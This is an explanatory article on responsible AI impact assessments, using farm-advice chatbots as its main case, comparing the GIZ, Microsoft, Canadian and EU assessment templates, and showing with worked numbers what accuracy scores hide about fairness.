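# Responsible AI assessments of applications: fairness, explainability and social impact beyond accuracy

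## What a responsible AI assessment is

A *responsible AI assessment* is a structured examination of how a particular use of artificial intelligence may affect people. It covers technical failure, unfair treatment, decisions that nobody can explain, and wider effects on a community. Development agencies, governments and companies run these assessments on chatbots, software that matches job seekers to vacancies, and programs that estimate which hospital patients will deteriorate. The assessments examine the use as well as the technology because a system can do well on a laboratory test and still harm the people it serves.

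### One application: advice for farmers

Farm-advice chatbots illustrate the difference well. Human advisers are scarce in many countries. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) puts the ratio at about one government adviser to 1,150 farmers in India and one to 5,000 in Kenya. From 2023 the Gates Foundation and GIZ, Germany's development agency, backed five chatbots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar to help fill that gap.

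In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) follow one question through an AI advisory service. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones and asks in Swahili when to plant. Speech-recognition software transcribes her question, and a translation program turns it into English. The service fetches a weather forecast. A large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text) selects the relevant planting advice from a library of farming documents and drafts an answer. Translation and speech-synthesis software turn the answer into spoken Swahili, which she hears five to eight seconds later.

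The language model is one link in that chain. A *model* is a trained component, such as a language model or a program that scores risk, considered apart from any use. An *application* is a model together with its data, prompts, thresholds, interface, staff and purpose. The *builder* is the organisation that makes the application, often with a model that someone else trained, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it on people. One organisation can be both, or several can share the work, as eight do on one of the five chatbots.

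Most published scores are for models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *AgriEval* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, has 14,697 multiple-choice and 2,167 open-ended questions from college-level and professional exams. A builder can use it to find out which model knows more agronomy.

Digital Green, the non-profit behind the chatbot FarmerChat, built a test closer to real use. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) took real farmers' queries, had agronomists correct a model's answers, and split the corrected answers into single checkable facts, such as a dose of urea and the day to apply it. They held back 1,197 queries for testing. They measured *recall*, the share of the experts' facts that appeared in the model's answer, and *precision*, the share of the model's facts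 that appeared in the experts' answer. Extra training on the expert material raised the recall of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, from 26.2% to 50.3%, but lowered its precision from 64.3% to 53.3%. On 200 pesticide questions, the rate of contradictions of expert advice fell from 3.2% to 1.4%, but the counts are small, at roughly six contradictions before the training and three after.

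Builders need this careful work, but the resulting score depends heavily on the scoring rule. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) reports 97.53% accuracy for another farm chatbot, but this does not show that it is twice as good as Digital Green's. Scores can also fail to distinguish between models. Agronomists who rated several language models on farm questions for Collis and colleagues gave all of them very high ratings, with no statistically significant differences.

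The models know a good deal of agronomy, but some farmers still get bad advice. In a survey of more than 800 users of the five chatbots, 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. About 30% of respondents had a university degree or similar qualification, so the share among smallholders is probably higher. Other errors occur before the question reaches the language model. Collis and colleagues describe speech software that transcribed the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" as a word for mosquitoes, and translation software that translated a spelling of "paddy" as "money". The agronomists' test set was 114 questions in written English, so it could not have revealed either error.

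Correct advice can also fail if farmers cannot act on it. Half of the farmers who had not acted on what they heard said that supplies were unavailable or that they lacked money. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm in her maize and recommends a spray she cannot afford, an answer that would get full marks on a benchmark.

A responsible AI assessment also covers who can contest the advice, and a farmer has to doubt advice before she can contest it. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, a survey of 450 Kenyan FarmerChat users in partnership with Digital Green, found that 99% considered the recommendations trustworthy and seven in ten had applied some in the previous 30 days. These figures measure trust, not whether the advice was right, and the more people trust a chatbot, the more harm a wrong answer does. *Asking the right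 questions*, from the food-policy research institute IFPRI, calls for clear points at which the chatbot signals that a query is beyond its scope and directs the farmer to a human adviser.

In a case from China, nobody clearly answered for an AI app's error. *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), published by the news portal 凤凰网, reports that a 67-year-old farmer in Anhui province named Wu asked a general AI app in July 2026 how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. He had used the app for over a year, warily at first, and its answers had been sound. This time the plan included fomesafen, a herbicide for soybean fields that kills sesame. He lost 150 mu (about ten hectares) of sesame. Wu said he had never noticed the small line at the top of the chat warning that AI output may contain errors. The company's customer service replied that the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines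 public information from the web. Staff logged his complaint and said they would try to trace the source.

Purpose-built services face the same problem with more parties involved. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report on an assessment of a farm-advice platform in Kenya and Bihar. Several organisations supplied its data, models and services, and the assessors asked which of them was responsible for accuracy, updates and repairing harm once advice reached a farmer. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call this "a question no model benchmark can answer". The platform's team had checked its answers against curated question sets and had people review sensitive topics. But it had no AI-specific plan for handling incidents and no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions to the model into the text it processes. Galdon Clavell and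 Magaard work for Eticas, the auditing organisation that did the assessment, so they have an interest in showing that it was useful, but a better accuracy score would not have closed these gaps.

### Assessments, audits and tests

The farm platform was one of thirteen applications that Eticas assessed with GIZ between 2022 and 2026. GIZ's *Responsible AI Assessments* (2024) describes the method, which the two organisations developed with a group of AI inclusion experts. *Ethical crash test for AI?*, from BMZ, the German development ministry that funds the programme, compares the assessments to car crash tests. The comparison is a little generous, because every car goes through the same collision, while an assessment depends on what the assessors think to ask and what the developers hand over.

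An *audit* is narrower. It is an independent examination of a specific system against evidence, with documented findings. Because their own thirteen assessments were light-touch, Galdon Clavell and Magaard decline to call them audits. Elsewhere, people use the word for almost any check on an algorithm.

A *stress test*, often called red teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make an application fail to find out how it can fail. For example, a tester might press a farm chatbot for the dose of a banned pesticide. If the tester succeeds, the failure is possible, but it may not be common. Finding out how common it is takes a *field test*, the observation of ordinary people using the application for its intended purpose. For the chatbot, that means observing what farmers ask, what answers they get, and what they then spray. Surveys are a cheaper substitute. 60 Decibels went further than most by comparing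 farmers' memories with the chatbot's logs, though nobody observed what the farmers did. Of the farmers in that exercise, 66% reported acting on an answer, and 80% of those described something that at least partly matched the recommendation.

It also matters who does the examining. People in the field distinguish first-, second- and third-party work, roughly as follows.

| | First party | Second party | Third party |
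|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The system's own developer or deployer | An outsider whom the developer, deployer or a funder commissions | An outsider acting independently |
| Who pays | The developer or deployer | Whoever commissions the work | The outsider or its own backers |
| Usual access | Full | Whatever the agreement grants | Often only public material |
| Who decides on publication | The developer or deployer | Usually whoever commissioned the work | The outsider |

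Auditors with more access to a system tend to have less freedom to publish what they find. Eticas got broad access to a Latin American government's model for scoring risks to children and delivered its second-party audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report. Amnesty International, acting as a third party, tried to audit a government data-matching system in the Indian state of Telangana. It could not get access but was free to publish what it learned. The labels can be applied inconsistently. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital tool, as second-party in their text and third-party in a table. Second-party fits better because the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit.

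### Fairness, explainability and social impact

*Fairness* means that an application does not treat some people worse than others without good reason. In 2019, a European Commission expert group described fairness as avoiding biases that marginalise or unfairly disadvantage individuals or vulnerable groups, according to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026). Mathematicians have several stricter definitions, which can conflict.

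Unfairness is easy to miss when answers are examined one at a time. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran two large experiments in which language models, including four leading ones, advised male and female job candidates on negotiating with an employer. The models recommended lower salary targets to women. They also gave more priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being when advising women, and to pay, mobility and advancement when advising men. Any single reply might pass as sensible career advice, so an examiner would have to compare the advice given to women and men to find the pattern. A test can make this comparison if it is designed to. Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues recommend gender-responsive benchmarks for AI that gives farming advice, along with design methods that involve users.

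*Explainability* is the extent to which a person can find out why an application produced a particular output. Different people need different explanations. Collis and colleagues value a document library partly because it leaves a "paper trail" that engineers can follow when an answer is wrong. The bean farmer on the phone needs a reason short enough to follow by ear and concrete enough to check with a neighbour or a seed dealer. An explanation also needs to come early enough to act on. When Wu asked, his app told him that fomesafen had killed his sesame, but the seedlings were already dead.

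*Social impact* covers effects beyond the individual user, on groups, institutions and the environment. *Risk and ethics assessment and the GAIA ethics toolkit*, on generative AI in farm advice, lists unequal power and gaps in accountability among the risks. These risks can arise through language. Collis and colleagues found English, Hindi and Swahili fairly easy to support, but Gikuyu and Bhojpuri much harder. A government that replaced its human advisers with a chatbot would therefore leave Gikuyu and Bhojpuri speakers with less help than before.

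### Three levels of harm

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes separating the model's output, people's interaction with the model, and its effects on society once many people use it. PxD, an organisation that works with governments on advice for farmers, similarly divides its evaluation of chatbots into the model, the user's journey and the system.

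The sesame case raises a problem at each level. At the level of output, the app recommended the wrong herbicide, which a good agronomy benchmark might have caught. At the level of interaction, a year of sound answers had made Wu less cautious, and the warning appeared where he did not look. Testing the model alone would not reveal either of these problems. At the level of society, an app can spread a mistake much further than a person can. One village adviser would give a mistaken recommendation to a few dozen people, but FarmerChat has nearly 600,000 users and could give it to a great many farmers in the same season.

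The levels also call for different methods. An examiner can test outputs in an afternoon. Studying interaction requires real users, and effects on society may take years to appear and are hard to attribute to any one application. This partly explains why benchmarks far outnumber field studies.

### Where the practice came from

The idea of studying consequences before acting comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Privacy officials adapted the approach in the 1990s, and EU data protection law now requires an assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. According to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), AI scholars drew on environmental and human-rights practice, and organisations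 at first treated AI assessments as an extension of their privacy and data protection reviews.

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed *algorithmic impact assessments* for public agencies. An agency would disclose its automated decision systems, assess their likely effects, let outside researchers examine them, and give the public a chance to comment and object. Canada's federal government introduced a compulsory questionnaire for automated decisions in 2019. Companies also wrote their own templates, including one from Microsoft in 2022. The field grew quickly and with little coordination. Bogucka and colleagues cite a review that found 38 distinct methods by 2021, which varied widely in topic and format.

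ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires organisations to assess consequences for individuals and societies. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on how to carry out and document such an assessment. The EU's AI Act also requires certain deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. The field has been slow to produce proof that any of this works, and Bogucka and colleagues note that organisations rarely publish evaluations of their templates.

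The existing evidence comes from templates, mathematics, experiments, stress tests, audits, case reports, legal filings and surveys. The test for each kind is whether the method finds harms that accuracy scores miss, and whether finding them changes anything. The assessment of the farm platform in Kenya and Bihar did find such harms. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard concede that a team that carries out every recommendation gains no certificate and no better access to funding, and that whether it acts at all depends on its own commitment and resources.

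## How the assessment templates work

Most assessments start from a template, a set of questions about an application and the people it may affect, sometimes with a scoring rule. Templates are the easiest part of the practice to copy, since even a ministry with no AI specialists can download one. The main templates differ in who answers the questions, how early they answer them, and whether the answers can change what happens to the project.

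### Two meetings and a short report

The method GIZ and Eticas used on the farm platform consists of two meetings and a short written report. They tested it in 2023 on seven projects in six countries, including ones on landslide detection in Rwanda and cashew disease in Ghana. GIZ published it in June 2024, and that edition is still in use. GIZ's *Key actions of FAIR Forward with links to key information* (2026) lists the assessments among the work of FAIR Forward, the agency's AI programme. GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward products for institutions, governments and development partners* (2026) offers other agencies an "ethics check" for AI.

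The assessors first collect whatever documents, data and models the project team can share. They ask the team to fill in a *model card*, a short structured description of the system, its data, its intended use and its test results. They also interview developers, managers or beneficiaries, for as little as ten minutes each. They then use this material to draft *bias hypotheses*, guesses about how the application could treat some people worse than others.

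GIZ gives examples of hypotheses from a project that estimated coffee yields from farmers' photographs. One was that the data would come mainly from farmers with smartphones. Another was that the people labelling the photographs would have fixed ideas about what a healthy coffee plant looks like. These hypotheses are probably the most useful part of the method, because each is specific enough to check. For example, a team can count how many farmers in its region own a smartphone and compare them with the farmers in its data.

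The first meeting, the *scoping call*, takes 30 to 45 minutes and covers five to eight open questions, which the team sees in advance. By the end, the group should have agreed which issues to pursue and which stage of the application's life to examine. They also discuss whether the final report can be public and how that might affect what people are willing to say.

The assessors take their questions from two guides. The *qualitative guide* is a bank of questions for each stage of an application's life, organised around the principles in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The *quantitative guide* covers methods and metrics for analysing data and models, including measures of fairness. The assessors are supposed to rewrite the questions for each case. For the coffee project, they turned a general question about what counts as a fair outcome into one about whether yield predictions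 might give cooperatives an advantage over individual smallholders, and men an advantage over women, when they applied for credit. The project was meant to estimate yields and pass on growing tips, so a team testing only accuracy would have had little reason to think about credit.

The second meeting, the *deep dive*, follows about two weeks later and covers ten to twelve questions in 90 minutes to two hours. Specialists in the subject and in inclusion join the project team. GIZ highly recommends, but does not require, inviting people who represent the end users. The two meetings together take less than three hours, which keeps the cost down but leaves no time for new testing.

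The assessors then write three to five pages of recommendations, with the most urgent first. Each recommendation should state a task, the person responsible and a due date. GIZ suggests at least a follow-up call, and preferably regular check-ins.

The published examples of recommendations are fairly general. For a chatbot that explained a country's data protection law, the assessors noted that its model might not answer every question, and recommended a feedback system and live monitoring. In the coffee example, the deep-dive questions listed names, ages, phone numbers and GPS positions as data the project might be missing, but the assessors also warned that location, farm size and past yields could identify individual farmers. Both concerns are reasonable. A team cannot check whether its predictions are worse for women unless it records farmers' gender, but recording more about farmers puts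 their privacy at greater risk. GIZ does not resolve this tension, so the people running the project have to decide how much to record.

GIZ states that an assessment is not an audit and does not guarantee that an application is legal or harmless. A single assessment also describes the application only at one point in time.

Another limit, which matters more for farm chatbots, is that GIZ tested the guides mainly on *supervised* systems, which learn from labelled examples. GIZ says that someone still needs to evaluate how well the guides suit generative AI. BMZ describes the seven pilot projects as "discriminative AI", meaning systems that classify or predict. A chatbot's answers are harder to check than a predicted coffee yield, which an assessor can compare with the harvest, because a farmer's open question may have several good answers and the chatbot may answer it differently the next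 day.

### Microsoft: listing the uses

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) accompanies a template that the company's internal standard requires. The team building a system fills in the template, partly in group sessions with colleagues from different specialisms. The first four of its five sections cover the project, its intended uses, its possible adverse effects, and its data. The fifth summarizes the harms and planned measures and ends with a sign-off.

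The team first lists every way it can imagine someone using the system, including outlandish ones, and then sorts the list. An *intended use* is one the team designs and tests for. An *unsupported use* is foreseeable, but the team has not designed or evaluated the system for it. *Misuse* covers hacking, deliberate harm and mistakes.

The guide uses the example of an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay. The intended uses are helping staff allocate beds and helping administrators schedule nurses. Unsupported uses include an insurer refusing to pay for longer stays, and staff turning patients away when the system predicts a full ward. The predictions could be equally accurate in all four cases, so a reviewer can learn very little from accuracy about which uses are harmful.

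The team then checks its list against two internal categories. *Restricted uses* are subject to conditions set by Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. *Sensitive uses* have an especially large effect on people or society, and teams must report them to that office. In the hospital example, every use on the list was sensitive, so the team submitted the system for review.

For each intended use, the team then describes who could gain or lose, what role people play in decisions, and how complicated the setting is. It also has to name the evidence that will show the system solves the problem and does so better than the alternatives. Microsoft warns teams against systems whose outputs do not represent what they are supposed to, such as one that treats a smile as a measure of emotion.

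The guide is less strict about what counts as evidence. Its list of acceptable sources includes marketing reports as well as experiments and fieldwork. A team could cite a marketing report and still satisfy the form, so a lot depends on who reviews it. Calling a use unsupported also does not prevent it. An insurer that obtained the hospital's predictions could still use them to refuse to pay.

### Canada: turning answers into a level

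The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a compulsory questionnaire for federal departments that produces a score. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The mitigation questions cover consultation and measures such as audit trails, privacy protection and a way for people to challenge a decision.

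| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The points for risk add up to the *raw impact score*. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, places the project in one of four levels. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% and above.

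Suppose a project has a raw score of 98 points, or 58% of the maximum. To get the deduction, the department needs at least 61.6 mitigation points, or 62 in whole points. The table shows the results below and above this threshold.

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mitigation maximum | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Raw score | 98 | 98 |
| Deduction | None | 14.7 |
| Final score | 98 | 83.3 |
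| Percentage of 169 | 58.0% | 49.3% |
| Level | III (high impact) | II (moderate impact) |

One extra mitigation point moves the project from high to moderate impact, although nobody has measured any harm in either case. The same can happen to any project with a raw score between 86 and 99. The impact level determines which safeguards the department must have, including the type of peer review and how much people must be involved in decisions. Reporting more safeguards in the questionnaire can therefore reduce the number the department is required to have.

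This rule is defensible because a department that already has audit trails and a good appeals process may need fewer extra safeguards, and the deduction gives it a reason to plan these measures early. But by that reasoning, the size of the deduction should depend on how much the measures reduce harm. Mantelero (2024), a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, objects that both the 80% threshold and the 15% deduction lack evidence.

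The weighting may also understate serious effects on people. Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about impact on people, and low scores elsewhere can dilute a high impact score. A system that got the maximum for both impact and decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 35.5% of the total, which is Level II, though no real project is likely to score that way.

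Missing information also lowers the score, because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets little or no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about. But on risk questions, a department that has not found out how its system affects disabled people gets the same points as one that has checked and found the lowest risk.

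In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one claims-handling system, the system got 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation, which was too few to reduce the risk score. This gave it a low rating, Level I, which required neither peer review nor public notice. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, then publish the final version. Publication is the tool's main strength, because outsiders can see how a department arrived at its result and dispute particular answers.

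According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), the Treasury Board team describes the tool as a work in progress and has changed its scoring over time, so levels from different years are not always comparable. The live questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, is open source, and anyone can run it as often as they like. A team can use it to see how a design change affects its level, but also to find out which answers would lower that level.

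### ISO/IEC 42005 and the European templates

ISO/IEC 42005 mainly covers when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible for it, who approves the result and when to repeat the work. The written record should describe the system, its data, the setting, the people affected, and the foreseeable benefits and harms. The standard includes an example template but no scoring rule, and each organisation sets its own thresholds for a closer review. This makes the standard easy to fit into a company's existing procedures, but a company with high thresholds can follow the guidance and still examine very little.

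European assessments of fundamental rights start from a list of legal rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and education. The most detailed recent method is in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), prepared for the European Commission's research ethics team. It is advice for applicants for EU research funding, and the Commission states that it is not official EU guidance. It includes one questionnaire for researchers and another for the experts who review their proposals.

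The researchers first describe the project and identify the rights it could affect. They then rate each of those rights separately. As Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports, the rating depends on four things:

- how probable the harm is
- how many people it could reach
- how serious it would be
- how hard it would be to put right

The first two determine the *likelihood* and the last two determine the *severity*. Each can be low, medium, high or very high. A four-by-four grid combines likelihood and severity into a level for that right. Researchers do not convert the levels into numbers or average them across rights.

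In principle, the data protection assessment that EU law already requires should also consider rights other than data protection, but Mantelero argues that in practice assessors pay them little attention. Rating each right separately makes it easier for a reviewer to notice when assessors have skipped one, such as the right to education.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of a different template, for organisations that must carry out an assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of that article. Article 27 requires a deployer to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they face. The deployer must also describe its plans for human oversight and for responding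 if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

The draft may still change. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and looking for deployers to test the questions on their own systems. It plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

Article 27 of the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the assessment, whereas Microsoft's template is for the team that builds the system. A hospital that buys a risk model knows its patients and staff but may know little about the training data, while the company that built the model knows the data but may know little about the hospital. The Act directs deployers to take account of the information the system's provider gives them, so the quality of that information limits the quality of their answers.

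### The choices behind the templates

The table compares who answers the questions in each template and what happens to the answers.

| Template | Who answers | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIZ and Eticas | Project team, with outside assessors | Three to five pages of recommendations | Voluntary follow-up |
| Microsoft | Team building the system | Written list of harms and measures | Internal review of sensitive uses |
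| Canada | Government department | One percentage and one level | Compulsory safeguards and publication |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation | Written record | The organisation's own approval process |
| EU research advice | Applicants for funding | A level for each right | Ethics review of the proposal |
| Draft Article 27 template | Deployer | Answers to set questions | Notification of an authority |

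Scores are easy to compare, and an organisation can attach fixed duties to them. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues propose FRIAct, a tool that gives each right a numerical score. Several of them work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Scores are likely to appeal to a bank because it may have many models and has to decide which to examine first.

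A numerical score looks like a measurement even when it comes from a series of judgements. Mantelero prefers words partly for this reason. "Very high" is worse than "medium", but nobody can say that it is twice as bad. Two teams can still look at the same facts and disagree about whether a risk is medium or high, and someone has to decide how the grid combines a low likelihood with a very high severity. Numerical scores seem reasonable for deciding which projects to look at first, but they are poor evidence that a project's risk has fallen by 15%.

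A single overall score can hide a serious problem that separate ratings for each right would show. Suppose an assessor rates a farm chatbot on eight rights and finds a very high risk for one and a low risk for the other seven. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average is 11 divided by 8, or about 1.4, which rounds to low.

But a manager still has to make one decision about the project from eight ratings, without a rule for combining them. If she used only the worst rating, a project with one serious problem would get the same result as a project with five. FRIAct uses numbers but keeps the rights separate, so an organisation can use scores without combining them into a single total.

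GIZ's guide recommends outside assessors because people close to a project find it hard to ask uncomfortable questions about it. This is plausible, although Eticas, which co-wrote the guide, makes its money from such work. Outside assessors also cost money, and GIZ acknowledges that its method is hard to scale and that small organisations may struggle to take part. By contrast, a government can send a self-assessment questionnaire to every department at almost no cost.

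A team, rather than one person, can complete a self-assessment. The Secretariat advises departments to use a team with mixed expertise. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025), which developed a rights assessment under Mantelero's lead, reached the same conclusion after trying it on real cases. The authority was applying for an award at the time, so its account is favourable. Microsoft's compromise is to have the team do the first assessment and a separate office review the sensitive uses, but that office belongs to the same company, so the review is still first-party.

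**Consulting affected people.** Affected people know things that no project document contains. The bean farmer in Embu, for example, knows whether she can afford the spray a chatbot recommends and whom she would ask if the advice seemed wrong. The templates give this knowledge little weight. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points in Canada's questionnaire, so a department that consulted nobody but got full marks for everything else would score 67 points, or 87%, which is enough for the deduction.

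*Proposing PaFRIA* describes a participatory version of the EU AI Act's Article 27 assessment. It cites the Act's Recital 96, which suggests involving stakeholders. A recital explains a law but does not itself create a duty. The main objections to compulsory consultation are practical ones. It takes time and money, participants may not be typical, and a team can ignore what it hears. These are good reasons to plan a consultation carefully, but a team that skips it will have to guess what farmers can afford.

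*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the Danish Institute for Human Rights and ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civil-society law, is mainly for public authorities. It says an assessment must inform the decision to deploy a system, and be able to stop the project, rather than just justify the decision afterwards.

Most of the templates give nobody an explicit veto. The GIZ assessors give their findings to the project team, and no authority has to approve the application before farmers use it. BMZ nevertheless compares the method to clinical trials, in which the authorities decide on a medicine only after enough research into its side effects. In Canada, a higher level brings stricter requirements, but even Level IV does not ban an application. Deployers under Article 27 will have to notify an authority of their results, but they will not need its permission.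 Reviewers of EU research proposals have more influence, because the applicants are seeking funding. Under their checklist, reviewers should ask for a rights assessment if a proposal lacks one.

The argument against a veto is that people will be less open if an honest answer could end their project. GIZ's advice to discuss early how publication might affect openness reflects a similar concern. But without a veto, people who want to launch on time may ignore a recommendation to delay. Referring only the most serious uses to a separate office, as Microsoft does, limits the loss of openness while still addressing the pressure to launch.

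### A template filled in for a farm chatbot

The phone service for bean farmers in Embu illustrates how much a template can help a team. The questions below are simplified from Microsoft's template, and the answers are examples based on published research about such services. The last column is not part of the template.

| Question | What the team could write | Evidence it would still need |
|---|---|---|
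| Who will use the system, for what, and where? | Smallholders in Embu County will phone for planting advice in Swahili. | Little, as this is the team's own plan. |
| How do people solve the problem now? | They ask a government adviser, but Kenya has about one for every 5,000 farmers. | Interviews about whom farmers ask when no adviser is available. |
| What evidence shows that the system is fit for this use? | Agronomists gave the language models very high ratings on 114 questions. | Error rates for transcription and translation on real Swahili calls, including calls from women and older farmers. |
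| Why is it better than other approaches? | It answers within eight seconds. | A comparison with farmers who get advice from a person or by radio. |
| What are its known limitations? | Gikuyu is much harder to support than Swahili. | The number of farmers who need Gikuyu, and what happens when they call. |
| What happens to people if it fails? | A farmer who follows bad advice could lose a season's crop. | How often bad advice reaches farmers, and how many act on it. |

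The team can answer the first question at a desk. It has a useful statistic for the second and could learn the rest in a few days of interviews. The third answer is the most misleading, because it is true and looks like strong evidence. A reviewer could easily accept it unless they knew that the agronomists' questions were in written English. In that case, they could send the team to record some calls, but the recordings would have to come from outside the template.

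The last question exposes a difficulty with the European method too. To rate a risk, the team needs to know its severity and likelihood. The team can judge severity in advance because it knows what losing a bean crop would mean to a household, but it cannot work out likelihood in the same way, because that depends on what farmers ask, how well the software recognises their speech and whether the farmers follow the advice. The EU's fundamental rights agency has called for an evidence base for assessing and mitigating such risks (FRA, 2025). Until one exists, a team may write "medium" because it seems a safe guess, and readers will not be able to tell whether the rating is based on evidence.

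Timing makes likelihood harder to estimate. Canada asks for the first assessment at the start of the design phase, which is sensible because the design is still easy to change. But the team knows least about how often the service will fail at that point, because no farmer has used it. Canada's second assessment, before production, still comes too early for evidence from normal use. To get a real figure for likelihood, the team has to return to the form after farmers have used the service for a season, with the call logs and findings from some visits to their fields.

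## What accuracy scores leave out, shown mathematically

Assessors who ask how often an application goes wrong usually get an *accuracy* score, which is the share of all answers that are correct. Accuracy is easy to calculate, but it gives every mistake the same weight and doesn't show who is harmed. A few made-up numbers show how much this can hide.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a hospital uses a program to flag patients likely to deteriorate. Of the 10,000 patients it screens, 1% do deteriorate. This 1% is the *base rate*, the share of a population that has the trait or outcome in question. The program flags 90% of the patients who deteriorate and does not flag 90% of the others.

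| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorates | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Patient does not | 990 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Four common measures come straight from this table:

- Accuracy is 9,000 correct answers out of 10,000, or 90%.
- The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of real cases that the program flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
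- The *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom the program flags anyway: 990 out of 9,900, or 10%. The other 90% is the program's *specificity*.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%.

Nurses would have to check twelve flagged patients to find one who was going to deteriorate. A program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate but would find none of the patients who were going to deteriorate.

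Compared with flagging nobody, the program finds 90 more patients and raises 990 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if missing a patient is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. In a hospital it probably is, because a false alarm may take a nurse only a few minutes. The ratio is harder to agree on elsewhere. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of the ratio from 2.6 to more than 15 for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. With the hospital's figures, the program would be worth using at a ratio of 15 but not at 2.6.

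Precision also varies with the share of patients who deteriorate. If the same program ran on a ward where 20% of patients deteriorate, it would flag 1,800 of 2,000 real cases and raise 800 false alarms among the other 8,000 patients. Its accuracy would still be 90%, but its precision would be 69%. A hospital reading a supplier's precision figure therefore needs to know what share of the supplier's patients deteriorated.

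Many programs give each person a score rather than a yes or no, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which a person is flagged. Developers often summarise such a program's performance by the *area under the ROC curve*. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

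The area under the ROC curve is a good way to compare how well two models rank people, but it doesn't account for the base rate or the threshold. A program that gives only the yes/no answers in the hospital example would have an area of 0.90 on both wards, even though its precision is 8% on one and 69% on the other. The area also doesn't measure whether the scores are correct as probabilities. Halving every score would leave the area unchanged because the ranking would stay the same.

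### Comparing groups

All of these measures can differ between groups, such as men and women, while the overall figure looks fine. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compare groups, but most of the debate concerns three.

*Equal selection rates* means that the program flags or selects the same share of each group. *Equal error rates* means that the groups have the same false-positive rate and the same *false-negative rate*, the share of real cases that the program misses. *Equal precision* means that a flag is equally likely to be right in every group. If the program gives scores instead of flags, the counterpart of equal precision is *calibration within groups*, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people in each group who score 30% should turn out to be real cases.

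The *selection-rate ratio*, a common way to report selection rates, is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the most favoured group's rate. If an employer's software shortlists 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.75. Under the US *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the rule began in employment discrimination law and has become a general convention in fairness research.

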